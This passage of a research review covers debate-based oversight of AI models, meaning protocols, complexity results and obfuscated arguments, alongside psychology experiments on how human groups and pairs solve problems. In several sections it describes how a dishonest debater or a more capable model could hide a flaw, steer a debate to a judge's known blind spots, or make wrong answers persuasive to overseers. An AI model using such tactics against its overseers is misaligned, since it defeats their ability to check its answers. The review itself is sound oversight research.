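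An honest argument may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can object that it must contain an error somewhere. Random checks barely distinguish a sound argument from one with a single flaw. If one of 1,024 steps is flawed, a perfect judge would have to check half of them for an even chance of finding the flaw. A judge who is right about 99% of steps would reject a randomly chosen step 1.1% of the time in the flawed argument and 1.0% of the time in the sound one. Random checks work much better on arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If an argument fails only when a tenth of its steps are wrong, a perfect judge making 22 checks would find an error in a failed argument 90% of the time.

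Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions whose full argument that debater can check, which cover far fewer problems than PSPACE. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification, where a person could split a question into parts that the model cannot answer and have no way of noticing that it cannot answer them.

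### Making the debater write everything out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided the problem by giving up the halving. One debater writes out every step of the argument, the other names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the number of human judgements also stays constant, however long the argument is.

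Hiding a flaw no longer works because the honest debater can check each step. Someone who denied that RSA-2048 has factors would have to write out a failed division for every candidate, which would take longer than anyone has. The added condition is that there must be a complete argument that a person could check step by step and that is short enough for a debater to write out. The judge also depends entirely on the second debater to object. In the version described in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the first debater wins automatically if the second doesn't object.

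A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, the debater predicts what share of people would find it flawed, say three-quarters. If the opponent disputes the figure, the judge checks it by asking enough people whether the study is flawed.

This version also requires that small errors in such predictions do not build up. If changing every predicted probability by up to one percentage point can change the probability of the final verdict by at most *K* points, the number of human judgements grows with *K*². In a long chain of judgements, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and then the method saves nothing. If *K* is constant, so is the number of judgements, but that number can still be very large. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million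 judgements of the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

### Estimating instead of locating

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of debate, that the debaters can explore a small part of an enormous argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but changed Bob's task. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has the direction right.

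Suppose one of *q* subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 1/*q* and she gains little, even though he hasn't found the flaw. The theorem shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can give estimates that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is already about a billion for ten subclaims, so each split must produce only a few subclaims.

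Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. An honest Alice can therefore win only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. To overturn her claim, Bob would need flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. So *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. If a claim is true only if all its subclaims are true, *ρ* equals the number of subclaims.

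The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ in a tree of depth *d*. In the ten-level tree where every claim needs both of its halves, *ρ* is 2 and the guarantee is only 1/2,048. The protocol takes less work than writing out the whole argument only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split, so it saves no work on purely conjunctive arguments. It will also reject some true arguments because they are fragile, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider unavoidable because the protocol cannot distinguish a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one. Their original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which three of them later found and corrected.

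*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the limit more precise. When debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for it, a quantity called fractional block sensitivity determines which problems can be solved efficiently by debate that splits them this way. Roughly, it counts the separate groups of subanswers that could each overturn the conclusion. The drug example has four such groups, while an argument that needs all 1,024 of its parts to be true has 1,024.

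### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must look up in the question or the transcript.

Any calculation with a yes-or-no answer can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down every gate's output, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify Bob's gate and three more for its output and inputs, which comes to 13 bits for a 1,024-gate circuit.

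They proved that, for every question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no debate can make it grow more slowly. Their bound also depends on the size of the calculation, so their conclusion that a million-bit question requires about 20 bits of reading regardless of its complexity is somewhat too simple. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the bound is 43 bits, which is still very little reading.

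These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice may have to write an astronomically long transcript, and Bob has to find the error in it. The theorem shows that the judge's reading time need not be the bottleneck, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power among their open questions.

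### Steps the judge cannot assess

The judge still has to get the last step of a debate right. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analysed what happens when a person who makes mistakes checks a model's claim in several rounds. More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time and wrongly fails a true one 1% of the time. After five checks, a false claim survives 3% of the time and a true one 95%. After 20, a false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, but a true one's chance has fallen to 82%.

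Systematic errors are more dangerous in a debate because a debater can look for them. Suppose a judge always misjudges the same 1% of steps, and a dishonest debater has learned which ones. A sound argument of 1,024 steps will contain about ten of them, and the dishonest debater only has to steer the debate to one. If the misjudged steps fall at random, the argument has only a 0.003% chance of containing none, the same figure as for the conjunctive tree. Needing only one successful attack therefore helps whichever debater knows where to attack, and a dishonest debater may find more weaknesses to exploit in the judge than in the argument.

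The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues handles random disagreement among judges, but they left open whether it still works when a judge is wrong about a fixed set of questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that a varied jury could reduce this risk. As with any vote, the jury would help only where most jurors did not share the error.

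A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to whether a conclusion follows from three premises, and the judge could check the logic without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues are unsure how well people can do this, and note that some conclusions depend on a method of reasoning, such as the proper weighing of probabilities, that the judge would first have to accept as sound.

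Knowledge that comes from experience is harder still to divide into steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between what people know by reasoning step by step and what they know from having seen many examples. A radiologist may be 90% sure that a shadow on a scan is harmless without being able to give an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure. In a debate, the radiologist could only appeal to experience, and a dishonest opponent could do the same. A stronger debater or a finer split would not solve this, because the answer itself is hard to demonstrate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a related limit in trials of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they report that a critic helped only when it classified answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. Barnes and Christiano suggest that when nobody can put knowledge into checkable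 steps, developers may have to establish whether they can trust what a model has learned from its training data, because a debate cannot verify each answer.

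## Laboratory experiments with human groups on single tasks

Debate and amplification both rely on people recognising a good answer or a bad step when shown one. Psychologists have long measured how well small groups do this. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her own husband is present. In the second, missionaries and cannibals must cross under similar restrictions. The third is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The groups solved 8 of their 15 puzzles (53%), and the individuals solved 5 of their 63 (8%).

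### Does the group merely contain a solver?

Shaw attributed the groups' success to discussion. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked whether discussion had contributed anything, since a group of four has four chances to include someone who could solve the puzzle alone. They calculated the probability that a group of *n* people would include such a person as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the proportion of individuals who could solve the puzzle. Jorgensen later gave the same formula for disjunctive tasks.

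| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups expected to contain a solver | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

For the husbands and the Tower of Hanoi, the difference between prediction and result could easily be due to chance. The prediction fails for the missionaries, but it relies on an individual success rate of zero, estimated from only 21 people. If one person in ten could solve that puzzle, all 21 would fail about 11% of the time, and 34% of groups would contain a solver. The overall figure of 53% is also less reliable than it would be from 15 independent attempts, because the same five groups made all of them, and two groups solved every puzzle while two solved none.

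Lorge and Solomon also considered groups in which no member can solve the whole puzzle. The catch in the husbands' puzzle comes at the start, when the boat should take only one couple even though it holds three people. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got this first move wrong, and no group did. The remaining moves are mostly repetition. Suppose 15% of people can solve both the opening and the rest, 15% only the opening, 15% only the rest, and 55% neither. About 48% of four-person groups will then include someone who can solve both parts. Another 13% will have no such member, but will have one who can solve the opening and another who can solve the rest. The total of 61% is very close to Shaw's result of three groups in five.

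Lorge and Solomon picked these percentages to fit, so the match is not evidence that their model is right. But the model explains how a group whose members think no better together than alone could still solve a problem that none of them can solve individually, as long as they recognise each other's correct steps.

Most later groups did worse than the Lorge-Solomon formula predicts. According to the National Academies' *Enhancing Team Performance*, freely interacting groups generally fall well below that prediction. The psychologist James Davis formed artificial groups by combining the results of people who had worked alone. These groups did significantly better than real groups on two of three problems. A model in which all members take an equal share of the group's time predicted how long the real groups needed. Under this model, members on the wrong track slow down the one who would have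 solved the problem alone.

### Social decision schemes

The Lorge-Solomon formula assumes that one member with the right answer is always enough. In 1973, in *Group decision and social interaction*, Davis proposed a more general theory. A social decision scheme gives the probability of each group decision for every way the members' opinions might divide before discussion. For a question with a right answer, let *d*ₖ be the probability that the group ends up right when *k* of its *n* members start out right. Then

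P(group right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *d*ₖ, over all *k* from 0 to *n*

Condorcet's formula is the case in which *d*ₖ is 1 when *k* is a majority and 0 otherwise, a scheme called "majority wins". A group needs only one correct member under "truth wins" and at least two under "truth supported wins". The table shows the results of all three schemes for groups of five when 30% of individuals know the answer.

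| Members who start out right | Share of groups | Truth wins | Truth supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | 36.0% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | 30.9% | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 13.2% | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 or 5 | 3.1% | Right | Right | Right |
| **Groups that end up right** | | **83%** | **47%** | **16%** |

A group of the same people answering the same question could be right 16% or 83% of the time, depending on how it treats a correct minority. An experimenter can measure individuals first, then groups, and see which scheme best matches the group results. A good fit doesn't prove that the groups used that scheme, because different values of *d*ₖ can produce the same total. Unlike Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model, all three schemes also assume that a group never finds an answer that none of its members had.

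Which scheme fits depends largely on demonstrability. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

- The members agree on a system of concepts for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
- Members who are wrong understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
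- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

Laughlin and Ellis argued that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer correct members a group needs to reach it. Groups solving mathematics problems come close to "truth wins", in which one correct member is enough. On vocabulary questions a correct member tends to need support, and on matters of taste the majority usually decides.

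According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, the strength of a correct member's argument, rather than the member's confidence, predicts whether the majority will change its mind. But people in organisations may agree for other reasons. The business professor Nate Meikle, quoted in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022), points out that someone may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer.

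For laypeople overseeing an expert model, the requirement that they understand the system is probably the hardest to meet.

### Groups that beat the best individual

Some of the clearest cases of strong synergy come from letters-to-numbers problems. The experimenter randomly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, and the solvers try to discover the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. They may also propose a complete code.

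If the answer to A + B is DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits can't add up to more than 17. Anyone who can add will accept this argument. Longer sums usually reveal more. Adding all ten letters always gives 45, so the two letters in the answer must stand for 4 and 5. A group can therefore improve on its members by choosing more informative sums or by drawing more conclusions from the answers.

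Laughlin, Bonner and Miner reported in 2002 that groups solved letters-to-numbers problems in fewer trials than the best individuals. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) tested 760 students, alone or in groups of two to five, and compared each group with the best of an equal number of individuals. Groups of three, four and five outperformed the best individuals, and the larger groups did no better than groups of three. Jarrett (2006), in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, reports that pairs only matched the better of two individuals.

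Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found the same pattern with 90 students, using the instructions from the 2002 experiment. Solvers had ten trials, and those who failed received a score of 11. Trios needed 6.7 trials on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs averaged 8.9, the same as the better of two individuals.

The trios finished sooner and reasoned better. On each trial, they had enough information to work out 1.6 letters on average, compared with 1.2 for the best of three individuals. They also seemed to waste fewer questions. Some solvers, after learning that A + B = F, asked for F − B, which could give them no new information. Among individuals, 60% made this kind of mistake at least once, compared with 53% of pairs and 20% of trios. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance.

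Wiley and Jensen suggest that a third member makes a group more likely to examine its members' suggestions critically. Wiley had earlier found that pairs of students often accepted each other's statements passively. Trios also seemed to make better use of one skilled member. When only one member could solve an algebra problem, trios did better than pairs, but there were only four such trios.

Better strategy does not seem to explain the groups' whole advantage. Carey and Laughlin, in an experiment cited in *The more the merrier*, told solvers which kinds of sums to use. Trios still generally beat the best of three individuals, and solvers did best when told to add all ten letters. Groups need fewer trials, but not less labour. In Wiley and Jensen's experiment, three people working for 6.7 trials used about 20 person-trials, roughly twice as many as one person working alone.

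Groups do even better on a logic problem that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on the back of that card could break the rule.

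In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, but 75% of the groups did. Truth wins predicts 38% to 43% for groups of that size. Part of the gap may be luck, because the 9% is only three people. If the true success rate for students working alone were 20%, truth wins would predict 67% to 74%.

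Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) provide more direct evidence in *DeliData*. They recorded people's answers before and after they discussed the task in online chats. After discussion, 64% of the groups did better than their members had done individually. In 43.8% of the groups that ended with the right answer, no member had started with it. The collection covers 500 groups and 1,974 people, according to *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), which uses it to test AI models.

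Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model suggests how these groups could have done it. One member might see that the 7 could break the rule, while another sees that the 4 could not. Each would then have half the solution, and both halves are easy to demonstrate.

Groups gain less on other logic problems. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, people evaluated syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Groups did better than individuals, but by much less than on the Wason task. They were only slightly better at resisting belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If most members find a bad argument's conclusion believable, there may be nobody to object.

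### Groups that only match their best member, or fall short

In the rule-finding experiment from the first section, four-person groups were only as good as the second-best individual at finding correct hypotheses. Laughlin and colleagues gave groups more evidence and more time in a second experiment, and the groups matched the best individual but did not do better. Groups in the first experiment had come up with hypotheses during discussion that no member had proposed alone, but very few were correct. A member with the right rule cannot prove it from examples, so they have less to show the others than someone who has worked out that D must be 1.

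In survival-ranking tasks, members find it even harder to show one another that an answer is right. In the best-known version, people imagine that they have crash-landed on the moon and rank 15 items, including oxygen, matches and a rope, by how useful they would be. The experimenter compares their ranking with one made by NASA experts. A member can easily explain why matches are useless without air, but would find it much harder to show that the rope belongs in sixth place rather than eighth. Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger found in 1982 that groups did about as well as their best member but no better.

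A demonstrable answer does not guarantee strong synergy. In 2002, Bonner, Baumann and Dalal had people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game with clear logical feedback. Three-person groups did about as well as the best of three individuals.

Groups have particular trouble when each member holds different facts. *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality* describes a murder mystery for three people, with 24 relevant clues. Each of the three suspects has six incriminating clues, and suspects B and C each have three more that help clear them. The full set of clues points to A, but the clues that everyone has point to B or C. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Members can find the murderer only by sharing the clues that only they have.

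Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this design in 1985. They asked groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. When everyone had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that no member saw all of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did.

One reason is that more people can bring up a fact they all know. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they have, a fact known to all four members will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. This is the Lorge-Solomon formula applied to facts instead of solutions. It is fairer to compare the group with one person who has all the facts than with its best member, because no member has enough information to do well alone. Groups do far worse than a person with all the facts. Amplification likewise depends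 on the person combining the answers to ask for the facts that matter.

In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested whether brainstorming groups do worse because their members have to take turns speaking. They put people in separate rooms and used signal lights to stop some of them from speaking while someone else was talking. These people produced far fewer ideas than those who could speak whenever they liked. According to the National Academies, Diehl and Stroebe called this loss "blocking", and organisations kept using brainstorming despite decades of similar results. People could avoid most of the loss by writing down their ideas separately before discussing them.

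Instructions about how to work together can also help. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which some groups learned to divide an estimation problem into smaller ones, while others only shared their first estimates. The groups that divided the problem did better by 0.26 standard deviations, so the average one beat about 60% of the others. Individuals who used the method alone did not get the same benefit.

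### Pairs with unequal abilities

Sometimes people can say how confident they are in an answer but can't give an argument for it. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs in this position in *Optimally interacting minds*. Each person saw two displays of six striped patches, with each display shown for less than a tenth of a second. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. By varying the contrast, the experimenters measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, which is higher for people who can detect smaller differences.

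Suppose a person's confidence is the strength of what they saw divided by the noise in their perception, and the pair follows whoever is more confident. The pair's sensitivity is then

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

After dividing by the noise, the random error in each person's confidence has a standard deviation of 1. If confidences in opposite choices have opposite signs, adding the two confidences gives the same answer as following the more confident person. The sum contains both signals, *s*₁ + *s*₂, while the standard deviation of its error grows only to √2.

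Two equally sensitive people are therefore 41% more sensitive as a pair than either is alone. But if the weaker person has less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger person's sensitivity, the pair does worse than the stronger person alone. This happens because the pair gives both people's confidence the same weight, even though the weaker person's confidence contains as much random error and less signal.

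*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with an earlier model by Robert Sorkin and colleagues. In Sorkin's model, people communicate what they saw and how reliable their perception is as separate pieces of information. The pair can then weight the evidence properly and reach a sensitivity of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below the better member's. The table gives the pair's sensitivity when the stronger member's is 1.

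| Weaker member's sensitivity | Coin flip when they disagree | Sharing confidence | Sharing evidence and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

In the first experiment, the members of all 15 pairs had similar ability, and on average the pairs beat their better member. To create larger differences, the experimenters then secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials, to both displays on others, and to neither on the rest. Pairs beat their better member when both or neither had noise, but not when only one did. When the weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger member. The results fitted the confidence formula and ruled out Sorkin's.

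Two more experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of learning the right answer. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still beat their better member. The second result is encouraging for oversight, where the right answer is often unavailable, but the gain depends on the two members being similarly able.

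In the opening example, one model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the other 60%, so the weaker has about 20% of the stronger's sensitivity. By the formula, if they shared confidence in this way, they would be right about 86% of the time, four points less than the stronger alone. The weaker would need to be right about 70% of the time for the pair to match the stronger alone. Even with ideal weighting, adding the 60% model would raise accuracy only from 90% to about 90.4%.

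These pairs couldn't learn whom to trust, because the noise switched between them at random and nobody told them about it. In the 2012 experiments, the noise stayed with one person, who still did not know about it, and Bahrami and colleagues found the same failure when pairs talked face to face. People who know that one of them is much weaker could follow the other. Developers often know which of two models is stronger, but an overseer who always defers to the stronger model provides no oversight.

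Confidence can also mislead people of equal ability. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes work by Asher Koriat in which pairs kept following the more confident member even when confidence pointed to the wrong answer, and so did worse than individuals. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* applies the formula of Bahrami and colleagues to pairs who communicate through touch rather than conversation. The formula still assumes that people are more confident when they are more likely to be right.

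### Students, short tasks and lucky winners

Most of these experiments brought students together for a single short session. Wiley and Jensen recruited theirs from an introductory psychology course, excluded groups of friends from the analysis and usually finished in under an hour. Teams that work together for months could learn who is good at what and lose less in discussion, but they could also settle into deferring to the same person. The National Academies cite some evidence that even experienced groups fall below the Lorge-Solomon figure, but note that researchers have hardly studied groups trained for their task.

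Choosing the best individual after the fact also selects for luck. The 30 individuals in Wiley and Jensen's experiment needed 9.7 trials on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Even if luck alone had caused these differences, the best of three would have averaged about 8.6 trials, almost the same as the 8.5 that Wiley and Jensen observed. Individuals who could solve the algebra problem did not do significantly better than those who couldn't. On a second problem, many of the best individuals would probably have performed closer to the average.

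The trios may therefore have beaten people who were barely more able than their own members. Of the experiments described here, only those with added visual noise deliberately created a large gap in ability, and in those, pairs usually did worse than their stronger member alone.

The members of these groups also had no reason to deceive one another. A student who proposed a bad sum was making an honest mistake, which the others only had to notice. An overseer may face a much more capable model that has learned to make wrong answers persuasive, and none of these experiments tested a group against such an opponent.

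## Experiments that compare human groups across many tasks

Trios beat the best of three individuals on letters-to-numbers problems but only matched them at Mastermind. Both are code-breaking puzzles with clear logical feedback, so it isn't obvious why the results differ. The two experiments had different researchers, participants and scoring, and any of these could be the reason. Most research on groups has this problem because most experiments use a single task. Researchers can address this by varying a task's difficulty while keeping everything else the same, or by giving many tasks to people from one pool under the same conditions.

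### One task at five levels of complexity

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign university students to rooms. Each student valued each room at a certain number of points, and the goal was to get the highest total without breaking rules about who could live near whom. The problem had five levels of complexity. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program took to find the best assignment.

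In the first phase, 1,200 people each solved five problems alone. In the second, 828 of them solved five more, either alone or in groups of three. Group members communicated by text chat and could all move students at the same time. For comparison, Almaatouq and colleagues drew sets of three people who had worked alone in both phases and picked one person from each set based on first-phase results: the highest scorer, the fastest, or the most efficient (most points per minute). A lucky result in the second phase therefore could not make anyone the best member. Managers also have to pick someone before the work is done.

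| Individual chosen for comparison | Groups' scores, all levels | Groups' speed, hardest level | Groups' efficiency, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Higher | Faster | Higher |
| Highest-scoring | Slightly lower | Faster | Higher |
| Fastest | Higher | About the same | Higher |
| Most efficient | Higher | About the same | Higher |

Groups were less efficient than the chosen individuals on the simplest problems, but this reversed as the problems became more complex. To find out why, Almaatouq and colleagues split the solving time into stages. At every level of complexity, groups lost roughly the same amount of time after finding their best solution, first by trying changes that didn't improve it and then by taking longer to agree to submit it. On the complex problems, they reached their best solution sooner, and the time this saved grew with complexity.

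These figures measure time on the clock and not labour, so the result favours groups mainly when an answer is urgent.

Groups also tried more assignments, and more varied ones, than the highest-scoring individuals, but the best assignment they found was no better. Groups failed to submit the best assignment they had found 14% of the time, compared with 6% for those individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest remedying this process loss by saving the best solution so that the group can return to it.

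A smaller experiment with the same task had the opposite result. In *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), groups of three talked by video. On easy problems, groups earned 100% of the possible points and individuals earned 94%. On harder ones, groups earned 90% and individuals 94%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had only seven groups at each level, and the analysis counted their 21 members as separate results, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. The harder problems had only eight students and eight rules. One member also controlled the shared screen, and Nederhand and colleagues suspect that the others left the work to that person. If so, how much a group helps on complex problems may depend on whether its members can work in parallel.

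### Twenty tasks under the same conditions

For *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting, Gandhi, Watts and Almaatouq collected 102 tasks from published research and described each by 24 features taken from five earlier schemes, including Steiner's. For 23 of the features, a panel of 121 online workers answered questions about each task, such as whether members could usefully work on separate parts, or whether others would recognise a correct answer once someone explained it. Their average answer gave each task a value between 0 and 1 on each of these features. The researchers rated the remaining feature themselves.

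They then built 20 of the tasks at three levels of complexity and recruited 1,231 people. Of these, 193 worked alone and the rest worked in 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. This gave 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size. Groups beat a random individual in 93% of these conditions and the best individual in 26%. Counted by task, they beat a random individual on 19 of the 20 tasks and the best individual on five. The best individual is the top scorer among three or six people who worked alone, so luck makes this standard somewhat harder to beat than the one in the room-assignment experiment.

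Depending on the conditions, groups did anywhere from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. A psychologist who had tested only Word Construction, in which people form words from letters, would have concluded that groups outperform their best members. One who had tested only typing would have concluded that groups beat the average person but not the best, and one who had tested only Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, would have concluded that groups have no advantage.

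Complexity did not have a consistent effect either. As the problems became more complex, groups' performance relative to the average individual again improved on room assignment, but it declined on Whac-a-Mole. Results also did not carry over reliably between similar tasks. In the experiments of Bahrami and colleagues, pairs whose members had similar ability had beaten their better member at spotting a high-contrast patch. But groups did not beat the best individual on Random Dot Motion, another visual judgement task.

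### Which features predict an advantage

Psychologists have usually dealt with such differences by sorting tasks into types. Joseph McGrath's well-known 1984 scheme has eight types, including planning, generating ideas and solving problems with correct answers. It puts Word Construction and Advertisement Writing in the same type, but groups beat the best individual only on Word Construction. Results varied almost as much within McGrath's types as across all the tasks.

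Hu and colleagues tested how well different descriptions of a task predict a group's advantage, which they measured as the group's score divided by the individual's. They fitted statistical models to 15 tasks and used the models to predict results on the other five. The table shows each model's typical error.

| Information about the task | Error, compared with best individual | Error, compared with random individual |
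|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.4 | About 0.8 |
| McGrath's types | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Ratings of McGrath's features | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| All 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Knowing a task's type did not improve the predictions. Using all 24 features reduced the squared error by about 43% compared with using McGrath's types. But an error of 0.28 is still large enough that a group predicted to score 1.1 times as much as its best member could easily score less than that member. And because all the accuracy tests used the same five tasks, they provide little evidence of how well the model would do on others.

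To see which features mattered most, Hu and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The most important was demonstrable correctness, which combines seven related features. It accounted for about 20% of the model's error in comparisons with the best individual and about 15% in comparisons with a random one. Creativity accounted for a little over 10% in both. The third most important feature was divisibility for the best individual and uncertainty about whether a solution will work for the random one, at around 5% each. Groups gained more on demonstrable, creative and divisible tasks, and less on uncertain ones. They did especially well at unscrambling words and especially badly at a moral dilemma.

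This agrees with Laughlin and Ellis's argument about demonstrability but contradicts a common intuition. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that people often expect groups to be best at ambiguous problems because they combine different perspectives, but that the process is inefficient and can lead to conflict.

Hu and colleagues chose among existing tasks and did not vary the tasks' features one at a time, so something else that checkable tasks have in common could explain part of the result. A more direct test would keep the problem the same and change only how easily members can check an answer. The study's 24 features also leave out Steiner's distinction between disjunctive and conjunctive tasks, which depends on how a group works. A developer designing a system of overseers has more control over how the group works than over the questions it must judge.

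### Creative tasks and brainstorming

The finding that groups do well on creative tasks seems to conflict with the brainstorming experiments described earlier because the two use different baselines. Suppose three people working alone list 10, 8 and 6 ideas, and four of the 24 are duplicates. Merging the lists leaves 20 ideas. A group that lists 16 has produced 1.6 times as many as the best individual but fewer than the merged list.

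Brainstorming researchers compare a group's ideas with the merged list from people working alone, while Hu and colleagues compared groups with a single person. In one of their tasks, people thought of ways to sort foods into categories, and groups had on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. If three equally productive people worked alone and had no duplicate ideas, their merged list would be three times as long as one person's. The results are compatible because a group can have more ideas than the best individual but fewer than the merged list.

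The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret the results on the five tasks where groups beat the best individual. On Word Construction, each member can add words to the total, so a group can win just by having more people. Creativity may predict a group's advantage partly because many creative tasks reward quantity in this way.

For overseers looking for flaws in an AI model's answer, the merged list is usually the fairer comparison, because a developer can easily have several overseers search separately and then combine their objections. Letting them talk is worthwhile only if it helps them find more real flaws or reject false ones more reliably.

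### Whether some groups are better at everything

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues argued in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010) that a group's success at one task helps predict its success at others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. They found a similar factor for groups, which explained about 43% of the variance in scores.

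A factor of this size requires only modest correlations between tasks. If every pair of *k* tasks has a correlation of *r*, the share of variance that the first factor explains is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.27, the share is 42%. Even five unrelated tasks would give 20%. At a correlation of 0.27, a group's score on one task accounts for only about 7% of the variance in its score on another.

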